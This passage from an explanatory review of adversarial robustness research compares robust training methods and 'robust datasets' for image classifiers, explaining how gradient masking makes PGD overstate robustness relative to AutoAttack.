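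If the loss surface is straight, the two gradients match, $r$ is 1 and the ceiling is $2\varepsilon$. As the surface bends, $r$ falls and the ceiling drops, to about 10/255 at $r = 0.5$ and about 5/255 at $r = 0$. SORA calculates the ceiling from a running average of $r$ and applies it to the next batch.

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA against other single-step methods at 8/255, with one fixed configuration per method. Of the methods in the table below, N-FGSM uses a larger random start, and AAER penalises training examples whose loss falls when they are attacked. PathMNIST is a set of small medical images, and ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes.

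| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On ImageNet-100, SORA's lead in robustness is small, and its main advantage is a clean accuracy eight to nine points above its closest rivals'. On PathMNIST, the other three methods in the table have almost no robustness. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and standard datasets such as CIFAR-10. SORA's robustness on PathMNIST seems to come mostly from the adaptive ceiling. Without it, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Even the full method's PGD score is ten points above its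 AutoAttack score, so PGD overstates robustness here too.

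## Can a robust training set replace adversarial training?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and must be repeated for every new network. If networks fail because of particular patterns in their training images, someone could remove those patterns once and publish the altered images for everyone else to use in standard training. Deleting the 900 weak features achieves this for the artificial dataset in the previous section, but in photographs the features to delete are not known in advance.

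Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. The researchers also tried to remove such patterns from a training set, and standard training on the resulting set seemed to produce a fairly robust network.

### Useful and robustly useful features

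Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is zero and its variance is one. How furry an image looks could be a feature. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

A useful feature therefore tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful if it keeps a correlation of at least γ when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

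$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. In the artificial dataset, an attack budget of 0.2 lowers the correlation with the label from 0.9 to 0.7 for the strong feature and from 0.95 to −0.95 for the average of the weak ones. Standard training depends only on the correlation without an attack, so it uses both kinds of feature.

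For a linear feature, the correlation under attack has a simple formula. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived it for a feature that multiplies the pixel values by a list of weights $a$, adds them up and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_a$ of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\sigma_a}$$

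For a maximum-norm budget, $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights, the same penalty as in adversarial training of a linear classifier. For a Euclidean budget, it is the Euclidean length of $a$. A feature is fragile when natural images vary little along it, because the attacker's small change is then large by comparison. Goh plotted a set of linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single feature in the set was both very useful and fragile. However, adding up many of the weak, fragile features produced one that was both.

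Goh also produced a useful, non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture meets the definition even though only its robust part is predictive. Finding a feature that meets the definition therefore does not show that photographs contain fragile patterns that are predictive on their own.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives better evidence. They attacked every CIFAR-10 training image, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so that a standard network would assign it to the next class in a fixed order. They then relabelled the image as that class. Every label now looks wrong to a person, since a photograph that still shows a cat is labelled "deer". A new network trained on this set nonetheless classified 43.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned this from the small perturbations, because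 relying on the robust features would have led it to the wrong class. Goh's mixtures cannot explain the result, because the attack would have reversed only the useless part of a mixture, and the network would have linked the predictive part to the wrong label.

In a variant with random new labels, accuracy was higher, at 63.3%. However, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses* that an attack can then give robust features a slight correlation with the new label too. The fixed order is therefore the cleaner test. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy in the fixed-order version dropped to 5.8%. Researchers still use the idea of non-robust features, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) connects them with the privacy of training data.

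### A dataset made with a robust network

If only robust features were useful in a training set, standard training should produce a robust network. Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues let an adversarially trained network determine which ones to keep. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially. They used a ResNet-50, a fairly large network, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and seven steps of PGD.
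2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random.
3. Change the random image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's internal representation of it is close to that of $x$.
4. Save the changed image with the label of $x$.

The internal representation $g(x)$ is the list of numbers from which the network's last layer computes the logits. Step 3 changes the image $x_r$ to minimise the Euclidean distance between $g(x_r)$ and $g(x)$. If $x$ shows a frog and the random image shows a truck, the result has a frog's representation and the label "frog", but it keeps patterns from the truck image that play no part in the representation. Across the dataset, these patterns should not correlate with the labels. This assumes that step 3 does not alter them, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

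They then trained networks on the new images in the standard way and tested the networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set against PGD attacks at two Euclidean perturbation budgets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.25 | PGD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
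| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Standard training on the robust dataset lowered clean accuracy by ten points and seemed to raise robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4% to 48%. The control dataset, made the same way but with a standard network in step 1, gave almost no robustness, so the gain depends on the robust network's representation. Other architectures showed the same pattern, which suggests the images do more than encode the weights of one particular ResNet-50.

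Even on these figures, the robust dataset falls far short of adversarial training. Part of the shortfall arises because the altered images differ from ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, the network withstood attacks on 77% of its training images, 62% of unseen images altered in the same way, and 48% of ordinary test images.

Ilyas and colleagues evaluated robustness with some care, running up to 2,500 steps of PGD and trying a different loss with 1,000 steps. Accuracy levelled off at 48.27% and never dropped by more than two points. But all these attacks relied on gradients, and AutoAttack did not exist yet.

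The recipe also begins with adversarial training, so it cannot replace adversarial training entirely. At best, one group would train a robust network once and others would reuse the resulting dataset. Ilyas and colleagues wanted mainly to explain adversarial examples. The same six people, writing as Engstrom and colleagues, present the dataset as a counterexample to the view that some part of standard training, such as gradient descent or a certain architecture, makes networks vulnerable whatever the data. They accept that the data is not the only cause, since overfitting to a limited sample can also make a network vulnerable.

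### Optimising the dataset directly

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to make a robust dataset without an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training searches for weights that give a low worst-case loss. Tsilivis and colleagues searched instead for a training set $D$ that would give a low worst-case loss to any classifier fitted to it:

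$$\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_D(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_D$ is the classifier that results from standard training on $D$. Improving $D$ by gradient descent requires knowing how the trained classifier would change if one pixel of one training image changed. For an ordinary network, that means differentiating through a whole training run. Kernel regression, an older method, avoids the problem because it has a formula for the trained classifier:

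$$f_D(x) = K(x, X)^\top K(X, X)^{-1}\, Y$$

$X$ contains the training images and $Y$ their labels. Each entry of $K$ is a kernel value, which measures how similar two images are.

Suppose there are only two training images, A with label +1 and B with label −1. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. A test image with a similarity of 0.7 to A and 0.2 to B gets a score of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it +1. An attack that changes the similarities to 0.4 and 0.5 lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the label. Because the similarities also depend on the pixels of A and B, gradient descent can adjust those pixels so the score stays positive under attack.

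Tsilivis and colleagues used neural tangent kernels, which compare two images by taking the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$. This value is large when the same change in the weights would raise the output for both images. If a suitably initialised network is infinitely wide and trains with a very small learning rate, the kernel stays constant during training, and a formula based on it gives the trained network's output. A dataset optimised for the kernel might therefore also suit real networks.

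Their method, adv-KIP, extends Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), a form of dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Take 40,000 training images and their labels as the starting dataset.
2. Draw 10,000 training images to stand in for test images.
3. Fit the kernel classifier to the dataset and attack the stand-in images with PGD at 8/255.
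4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to every pixel and label in the dataset.
5. Adjust the dataset slightly to lower this loss, then go back to step 2.

The procedure stops when robust accuracy on held-out images no longer rises. It uses the attacked images only to measure the loss and never adds them to the dataset. The optimised images still look much like the originals.

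The final classifier, using the kernel of a three-layer fully connected network, had 60.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.30% under PGD. On MNIST, 5,000 optimised images and a convolutional kernel gave 96.31% clean accuracy and 76.62% under PGD at a budget of 0.3. KIP without the attack in step 3 gave at most 2.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even under FGSM, so compressing a dataset does not by itself make classifiers robust.

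### PGD and AutoAttack disagree

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained four convolutional networks on the optimised CIFAR-10 images. The smallest, which they call the simple CNN, has three convolutional layers. They also used Ilyas and colleagues' recipe to make a second robust dataset from a network trained adversarially in the maximum norm. The table compares training on each dataset with adversarial training of the same four networks. The attacks have a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, and PGD takes 20 steps.

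| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | Standard, adv-KIP dataset | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| | Standard, Ilyas-type dataset | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | Standard, adv-KIP dataset | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% |
| | Standard, Ilyas-type dataset | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% |
| | Adversarial | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
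| VGG11 | Standard, adv-KIP dataset | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| | Standard, Ilyas-type dataset | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| | Adversarial | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | Standard, adv-KIP dataset | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| | Standard, Ilyas-type dataset | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

The simple CNN trained on the adv-KIP dataset scores 67% under PGD but 0% under AutoAttack. Its PGD score is more than twice that of its adversarially trained counterpart, and higher than the 59.53% that the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 re-test kept under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network, however, loses only about five points between the two attacks. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the adv-KIP networks also fall from about 97% under PGD to 0% under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained network falls from 95.82% to 88.77%.

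The adversarial baselines are weak by normal standards, because the networks are small and Tsilivis and colleagues used no data augmentation (random shifts, flips and similar changes to the training images). The robust datasets still do worse than these baselines in every case.

ResNet20 is an exception because it already fails under PGD. It has the highest clean accuracy of the four networks on both robust datasets, but its accuracy under PGD is only 0.20% on one and 7.35% on the other. Tsilivis and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that ResNet20 may learn features unlike those of the other networks, and that it makes poor use of the features that matter to a fully connected kernel. The second suggestion cannot fully explain the result, since ResNet20 also does badly on the Ilyas-type dataset, which involves no kernel. The result does show that a good PGD score depends on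 the network as well as the dataset, which is a drawback for a data-level defence meant to work for anyone who downloads the images.

Tsilivis and colleagues also ran each part of AutoAttack separately. These are the results for the adv-KIP dataset at 8/255:

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 66.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
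| AlexNet | 44.55% | 1.44% | 7.42% | 5.41% |
| VGG11 | 48.81% | 0.63% | 6.33% | 9.06% |
| ResNet20 | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |

Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it does far better than the cross-entropy attack. Athalye and colleagues listed this as a sign of gradient masking. But the targeted DLR attack and FAB follow gradients and break the networks just as thoroughly. The gradients of the logits must therefore still point towards adversarial examples, and the problem is mostly the cross-entropy loss that PGD uses. The pattern is the same on the Ilyas-type dataset, where the simple CNN keeps 52.18% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and less than 0.1% under each of the other three.

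Networks trained on these datasets remain vulnerable even when the attack budget is smaller. At 4/255, half the usual limit, the simple CNN trained on the adv-KIP dataset has 0.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, and VGG11, the best of the four networks, has 6.20%.

Some robustness remains at a Euclidean budget of 64/255, or about 0.25. VGG11 keeps 31.41% accuracy under attack when trained on the adv-KIP dataset and 26.33% when trained on the robust dataset that Ilyas and colleagues published. The other three networks keep between 7% and 10% when trained on the published dataset. Ilyas and colleagues measured 48% with PGD at almost the same budget, though with a ResNet-50 and a different training procedure. So the published dataset may give some protection against very small changes, but much less than the PGD figure suggests. At twice the 64/255 budget, VGG11 keeps 6.94% and the other three less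 than 1%.

### How training data can hide the gradients

An ordinary network trained on one of these datasets has none of the causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues found in other defences. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore tracked the simple CNN's loss on test images during training, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, separately for images the network got right and wrong.

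The loss and the gradient gradually vanished on correctly classified images and grew on misclassified ones. In the curves that Tsilivis and colleagues published in an earlier workshop version, the average loss on misclassified images climbs into the hundreds, whereas a network that spread its probability evenly over the ten classes would have a loss of 2.3. The network became extremely confident about nearly all test images, including those it got wrong. With adversarial training, by contrast, the loss fell on both groups of images, and the network ended up less confident than its accuracy justified.

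The vanishing gradient matters because it occurs on correctly classified images, which are the ones an attack has to turn into errors. The larger gradients on misclassified images don't help the attacker, since those images already count as errors.

In the earlier example with logits of 600, 400 and 100, rounding removed the cross-entropy gradient. Much smaller gaps between logits already do damage, as an illustration with two classes shows. (The numbers are not measurements from these networks.) The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a pixel is

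$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $i$ the wrong one. The first term tells the attack how to lower the correct class's logit, and the second how to raise the wrong one's. Their sizes depend on the gap between the two logits:

| Logit gap $z_y - z_i$ | $p_y$ as a 32-bit number | Factor in first term, $p_y - 1$ | Factor in second term, $p_i$ |
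|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 40, the exact probability of the correct class is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Near 1, 32-bit numbers are roughly 10⁻⁷ apart, so the computer stores the probability as 1 and the first term becomes zero. The attack then has no information about how to lower the correct class's logit. The second term remains nonzero because 32-bit numbers can represent very small values near zero, but it is so small that later calculations may lose it. At a gap of 110, both terms are zero. As Croce and Hein point out, the sign of the gradient is then also zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

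None of this makes the image harder to misclassify, since rescaling the logits doesn't change the predicted class. Attacks that use differences between logits are unaffected, which is consistent with the results for AutoAttack's individual attacks. The large losses on misclassified images also suggest that such gaps are realistic for these networks. When a network is confident and wrong, its cross-entropy loss nearly equals the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, so a loss of 100 means the two differ by about 100.

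According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), Carlini and Wagner noticed in 2017 that cross-entropy gradients can vanish and cause attacks to fail. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to rounding and to numbers too small to store, and show that the errors depend on the gap between the two highest logits. One remedy is to divide all logits by this gap before applying softmax. In the example, the gap of 40 becomes 1, the wrong class gets a probability of 0.27, and both terms of the gradient become nonzero again. PGD can then follow the gradient, with no change to the network.

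It is less clear why these datasets make networks so confident. With adv-KIP, the optimisation itself may be partly responsible. Changing the dataset can lower the loss in step 4 either by making the classifier robust or by making the attack in step 3 less effective. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the kernel classifier's average gradient on held-out images shrank as the dataset was optimised, so the optimisation seems to have worked at least partly by weakening the attack. This explanation does not apply to the Ilyas-type dataset, because that recipe runs no attack after step 1.

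For CIFAR-10, Tsilivis and colleagues trained the simple CNN, AlexNet and VGG11 on both datasets for up to 2,000 epochs, ten times as many as for the adversarial baselines. An adversarial epoch with seven-step PGD takes about eight times as much computation as a standard one, so a full run of 2,000 standard epochs saves no computation. On the adv-KIP dataset, the simple CNN's clean accuracy rose quickly, but its PGD accuracy started to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had reached zero. Tsilivis and colleagues think the delay may occur because the kernel formula describes a network at the end of training. However, the accuracy curves look very similar for the Ilyas-type dataset, which was made without a kernel formula.

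Growing confidence would explain both curves. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy loss further by widening the gaps between logits, and wide gaps make PGD fail. Tsilivis and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the stopping point by PGD accuracy, which would favour the runs with the most masking. They list no equally long runs on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, which would help to separate the effect of the dataset from that of the training. Ilyas and colleagues had used data augmentation, which makes it harder for a network to reach high confidence on every training image, and a later re-test restores the augmentation.

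### Attempted repairs and an open question

In the workshop version, Tsilivis and colleagues proposed three changes to adv-KIP: penalising small gradients while optimising the dataset, using other attacks in step 3, and balancing clean and robust loss in step 4. They tested the last two in the final version. In step 3, they replaced the attack's cross-entropy loss with the DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. In step 4, they replaced the loss with the TRADES loss.

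| Network | DLR attack: PGD | DLR attack: AutoAttack | TRADES loss: PGD | TRADES loss: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 64.88% | 0.00% | 58.03% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 47.08% | 0.11% | 47.08% | 0.29% |
| VGG11 | 62.76% | 2.11% | 60.61% | 3.58% |

Neither change helped much, even though the DLR version should have blocked the easiest way to weaken the attack in step 3. It may have failed because the change affects only the kernel classifier during the optimisation. The network still trains afterwards with ordinary cross-entropy and no attack, so nothing prevents it from becoming overconfident.

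The AutoAttack results undermine only one of Ilyas and colleagues' two main experiments. The 43.7% accuracy from seemingly mislabelled images is a clean accuracy, so it does not depend on the quality of any attack, and it is still evidence that photographs contain useful, non-robust features. But the claim that removing these features from the data makes standard training produce a robust network was based on PGD scores. The removal may have been incomplete, since step 3 of their recipe could have changed patterns outside the robust network's representation. Even complete removal might not be enough, because a network can also become sensitive to patterns that predict nothing, for instance through overfitting.

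A robust dataset is possible in principle. Engstrom and colleagues mention an artificial dataset of squares on which standard networks stay robust as long as they do not overfit and all the labels are correct. It is harder to say whether anyone can build such a dataset from photographs, and none of the datasets here produced robust networks at the usual budget.

Tsilivis and colleagues end with the puzzle of why adversarial training, which changes the weights, gives robustness that survives AutoAttack, while adv-KIP, which changes the data, does not. Both methods minimise a worst-case loss, which they estimate with PGD and usually with cross-entropy. Adversarial training can also mask gradients, as catastrophic overfitting with FGSM shows, but Athalye and colleagues tried other optimisation-based attacks on the PGD version and concluded that it does not obfuscate gradients.

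One difference is that adversarial training recomputes its attacks as the weights change, whereas a finished dataset stays the same even when the network becomes sensitive to a new pattern. But this does not explain why adversarial training with PGD so rarely produces the kind of masking seen with adv-KIP, since a network that made PGD fail through overconfidence would also have a low training loss. Tsilivis and colleagues leave that question open.

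## Do other training recipes or newer datasets change the answer?

Tsilivis and colleagues got near-zero AutoAttack scores in a severe test that used small networks, no data augmentation and, in most cases, a perturbation budget of 8/255. A more ordinary training recipe might recover some of the robustness, and newer datasets might also do better.

### Restoring data augmentation

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made robust versions of CIFAR-10 with Ilyas and colleagues' recipe and trained ResNet-18 networks on them for 50 epochs. One experiment varied only the augmentation. Cropping adds a four-pixel border and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window, and colour jitter randomly shifts the colours.

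| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 | AutoAttack, maximum norm 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour jitter | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Flips and crops more than double robust accuracy but raise clean accuracy by only four points. The robustness gain is probably real, because AutoAttack still works on models whose overconfidence makes PGD fail. Less overfitting is a likely reason for the gain.

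These figures are compatible with the near-zero ones. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, Tsilivis and colleagues' best network had 6.94% robust accuracy without augmentation, close to the 8.24% here. With flips and crops, the score here is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD on a larger network. In the maximum norm, the near-zero scores were measured at 8/255, twice the budget in the table. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) provide an independent check in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*. They used crops and flips to train a ResNet-18 on the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues published, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.36% at 2/255 and 14.56% at 4/255.

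Training on the robust dataset gives some robustness to small perturbations, and Ilyas and colleagues' original accuracy figure at a budget of 0.5 was roughly right for networks trained with augmentation. That figure is still far below the 70.90% accuracy that their adversarially trained network kept under PGD at the same budget.

The table comes from a revised version of Li, Wang and colleagues' paper. The version in the conference proceedings reports much lower robustness. For a dataset made with a network robust in the Euclidean norm, it gives an AutoAttack accuracy of 3.65% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and 0.54% at 4/255, compared with 18.93% and 12.37% in the revised version. Augmentation alone cannot explain the difference, because the conference version lists augmentation as on, yet its scores are lower than even the revised scores without augmentation.

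The two versions also differ on gradient masking. In the conference version, accuracy at the Euclidean budget was 15.71% under PGD but 3.65% under AutoAttack, and the researchers suspected that making the images with PGD had led to masking. The revised version drops this explanation, and its accuracies under the two attacks differ by only about two points at 4/255 (14.35% and 12.37%). It also narrows the conclusion, calling robust datasets insufficient for "universal" robustness rather than for robustness under AutoAttack. The revised figures deserve more weight because they are close to Wu and colleagues' 14.56%.

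### Encoders trained without labels

Many vision systems start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation) for other components to use. Self-supervised methods train the encoder without labels. If robustness is a property of the images, it should carry over to encoders trained in this way. Li, Wang and colleagues tried three methods:

- Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image. It trains the encoder to give them similar representations and to keep different images apart.
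- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. The researchers used the numbers in one of its inner layers as the representation.

Each encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 or on one of two robust versions of it, one made with an adversarially trained classifier and the other with an adversarially trained contrastive encoder. A linear classifier was then added to each encoder and trained on the same images with their labels, and the combined model was tested with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 4/255.

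| Training images | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22% | 2.33% | 3.41% | 0.00% |
| Robust, made with a classifier | 0.23% | 2.73% | 2.54% | 3.52% |
| Robust, made with a contrastive encoder | 1.28% | 1.16% | 1.19% | 2.21% |

The robust images made almost no difference to the self-supervised encoders. Masked and diffusion encoders keep 2% to 3% even with ordinary images, perhaps because their encoding involves randomness. (The supervised figures are the same in both versions of the paper, so whatever lowered the conference scores may have lowered them too.) Augmenting the images while training the linear classifier did not help either.

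This result is weaker evidence against robust datasets than it seems. The recipe leaves most fragile patterns in the images and removes only their correlation with the labels, so using them doesn't help a supervised network predict the labels. A self-supervised encoder trains without labels, so removing that correlation doesn't affect it. Masked image modelling may even reward the encoder for representing fine patterns, since the model has to reconstruct them.

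The researchers also trained the same kinds of model on non-robust datasets, which consist of relabelled adversarial examples like those of Ilyas and colleagues. They scored how useful each dataset was relative to the original images.

| CIFAR-10 version | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |

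The non-robust dataset is slightly more useful than the robust one for supervised training, but much less useful for the other three methods. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, its scores are 0.645 for supervised training and between 0.07 and 0.15 for the other methods. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for a particular way of training, rather than real features of the images.

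Labels also complicate this comparison. In the non-robust set, only a faint perturbation matches the label. An encoder trained without labels is unlikely to pick out that perturbation and will mostly represent whatever the photograph shows. The low scores therefore limit how far Ilyas and colleagues' finding generalises, but they do not contradict it, because it was about supervised classifiers.

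Another test avoids part of this problem by making the perturbations with self-supervised models instead. Training on perturbations from a contrastive encoder gave 41.80% accuracy for another contrastive encoder, 22.18% for supervised training, 14.33% for masked modelling and 11.91% for diffusion. Masked and diffusion models also did best on perturbations from their own kind of model. So each training method seems to have its own fragile patterns.

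The same divide appeared when Li, Wang and colleagues transferred adversarial examples between networks. Examples transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network with the same architecture. In a related test, a classifier built on a contrastive encoder had 78.51% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 70.31% under an attack on the encoder's training objective, 33.20% under a simpler attack that pushed the representation away from the original, and 0.78% under an attack on the classification loss. Anyone who tests an encoder only with attacks on its training objective could therefore badly overestimate the robustness of a classifier built on it.

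The researchers infer that vulnerability may not come from the data alone, and that real robustness may require treating both the data and the model. Their experiments support the first claim, at least for this recipe, since networks trained on the robust datasets were much less robust than the adversarially trained networks used to make those datasets. They did not test the second claim, because none of their experiments combines a robust dataset with adversarial training.

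### A full-size dataset made for a real network

Wu and colleagues tried to improve the dataset. Their method has the same aim as adv-KIP but uses a neural network instead of a kernel. They had no formula for the trained classifier, so they approximated it with a single training step.

The new dataset starts as a copy of the original, and the labels never change. The method repeats three steps on small batches:

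1. Update the network's weights once by standard training on the current robust images.
2. Attack the corresponding original images with PGD.
3. Change the robust images slightly so that the update in step 1 would have given a lower loss on the attacked images.

A short calculation shows what step 3 does. Let $\theta$ be the weights and γ the learning rate. Let $g_{\text{rob}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the robust images with respect to the weights, and $g_{\text{adv}}$ the corresponding gradient on the attacked images. The update changes the weights by $-\gamma g_{\text{rob}}$, so for a small step

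$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \gamma g_{\text{rob}}) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \gamma\, g_{\text{adv}}^\top g_{\text{rob}}$$

The loss on attacked images falls fastest when the two gradients point the same way. Step 3 therefore adjusts the stored images until a standard training step on them resembles a step of adversarial training. This resemblance holds for the weights encountered while the method ran, but it isn't guaranteed for a new network that passes through different weights.

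Wu and colleagues proved that the idea works on the artificial data with one strong feature and many weak ones. If an optimiser could minimise their objective exactly, a linear classifier trained on the resulting dataset would ignore every weak feature. One such dataset keeps the strong feature and sets all the weak ones to 1. If the strong feature matches the label 97% of the time, the classifier has at least 97% clean accuracy, and the same robust accuracy for any budget below 1. The proof does not cover deep networks or the one-step approximation.

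The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured as accuracy under AutoAttack in the maximum norm. Two of the other datasets consist of saved adversarial examples with their correct labels.

| Training images | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28% | 0.02% |
| Saved adversarial examples from a standard network | 48.21% | 17.86% |
| Saved adversarial examples from a robust network | 10.51% | 0.21% |
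| Ilyas and colleagues' published dataset | 36.36% | 14.56% |
| Wu and colleagues' robust dataset | 54.74% | 26.79% |

Clean accuracy with the new dataset was 87.19% in the 2/255 test and 85.55% in the 4/255 test, compared with 93.23% for the original images. Its AutoAttack scores are the best of any dataset discussed here, but a much simpler method, attacking a standard network once and saving the results, comes surprisingly close. It scores 48.21% at 2/255, well above the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues built with a robust network. Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples evidently provides some robustness at these budgets, although Mądry and colleagues' experience with transferred examples suggests that the trained network would not withstand a strong white-box attack at 8/255.

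Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a standard classifier on each dataset rather than training from random weights, so every network had already learned from the original photographs. Training from scratch on only the robust images might give a different result. The researchers found that the robust dataset worked with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 networks as well as with the ResNet-18 used to make it.

Wu and colleagues left adversarial training out of the comparison, partly because it produces a classifier, not a dataset, and partly because it takes too long. Learning the dataset took about two hours on one graphics processor and fine-tuning took at most ten minutes, while they say adversarial training takes more than a day. That is slow compared with Wong and colleagues' PGD training, which took 69 minutes. It also gave robustness at a perturbation size of 8/255, for which Wu and colleagues report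 no CIFAR-10 results.

### Robust datasets of a few hundred images

Later work has mostly aimed for both robustness and compression. Dataset distillation commonly reduces CIFAR-10 from 5,000 training images per class to 50 (500 images in total), 10 or one. The goal is to let anyone train a fairly robust network quickly, without running attacks.

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, start from adversarially trained networks. Their method, MAT, trains such a network on the full dataset and saves its weights along the way. It then adjusts a small set of synthetic images so that standard training on them moves a network's weights along the same path. Suppose the saved weights are $\theta_t$ at one point and $\theta_{t+M}$ some time later. MAT starts a student network at $\theta_t$, trains it on the synthetic images for $N$ steps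 to get $\theta^S_{t+N}$, and measures how far it ends from the target:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{\lVert \theta^{S}_{t+N} - \theta_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{t+M} - \theta_t\rVert^2}$$

A student that never moves has a loss of 1, and one that covers half the distance in a straight line has a loss of 0.25. The method changes the synthetic images to reduce this loss and repeats the process from other starting points.

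With ten images per class, replacing standard training paths with adversarial ones lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 5.55% to 4.80%. Lai and colleagues found that weights change more abruptly during adversarial training, which makes the path hard to follow. They smoothed it by replacing each saved set of weights with a running average of the current and earlier ones. Smoothing raised accuracy to 7.03% for standard paths and 11.85% for adversarial paths, so the larger gain needs both changes.

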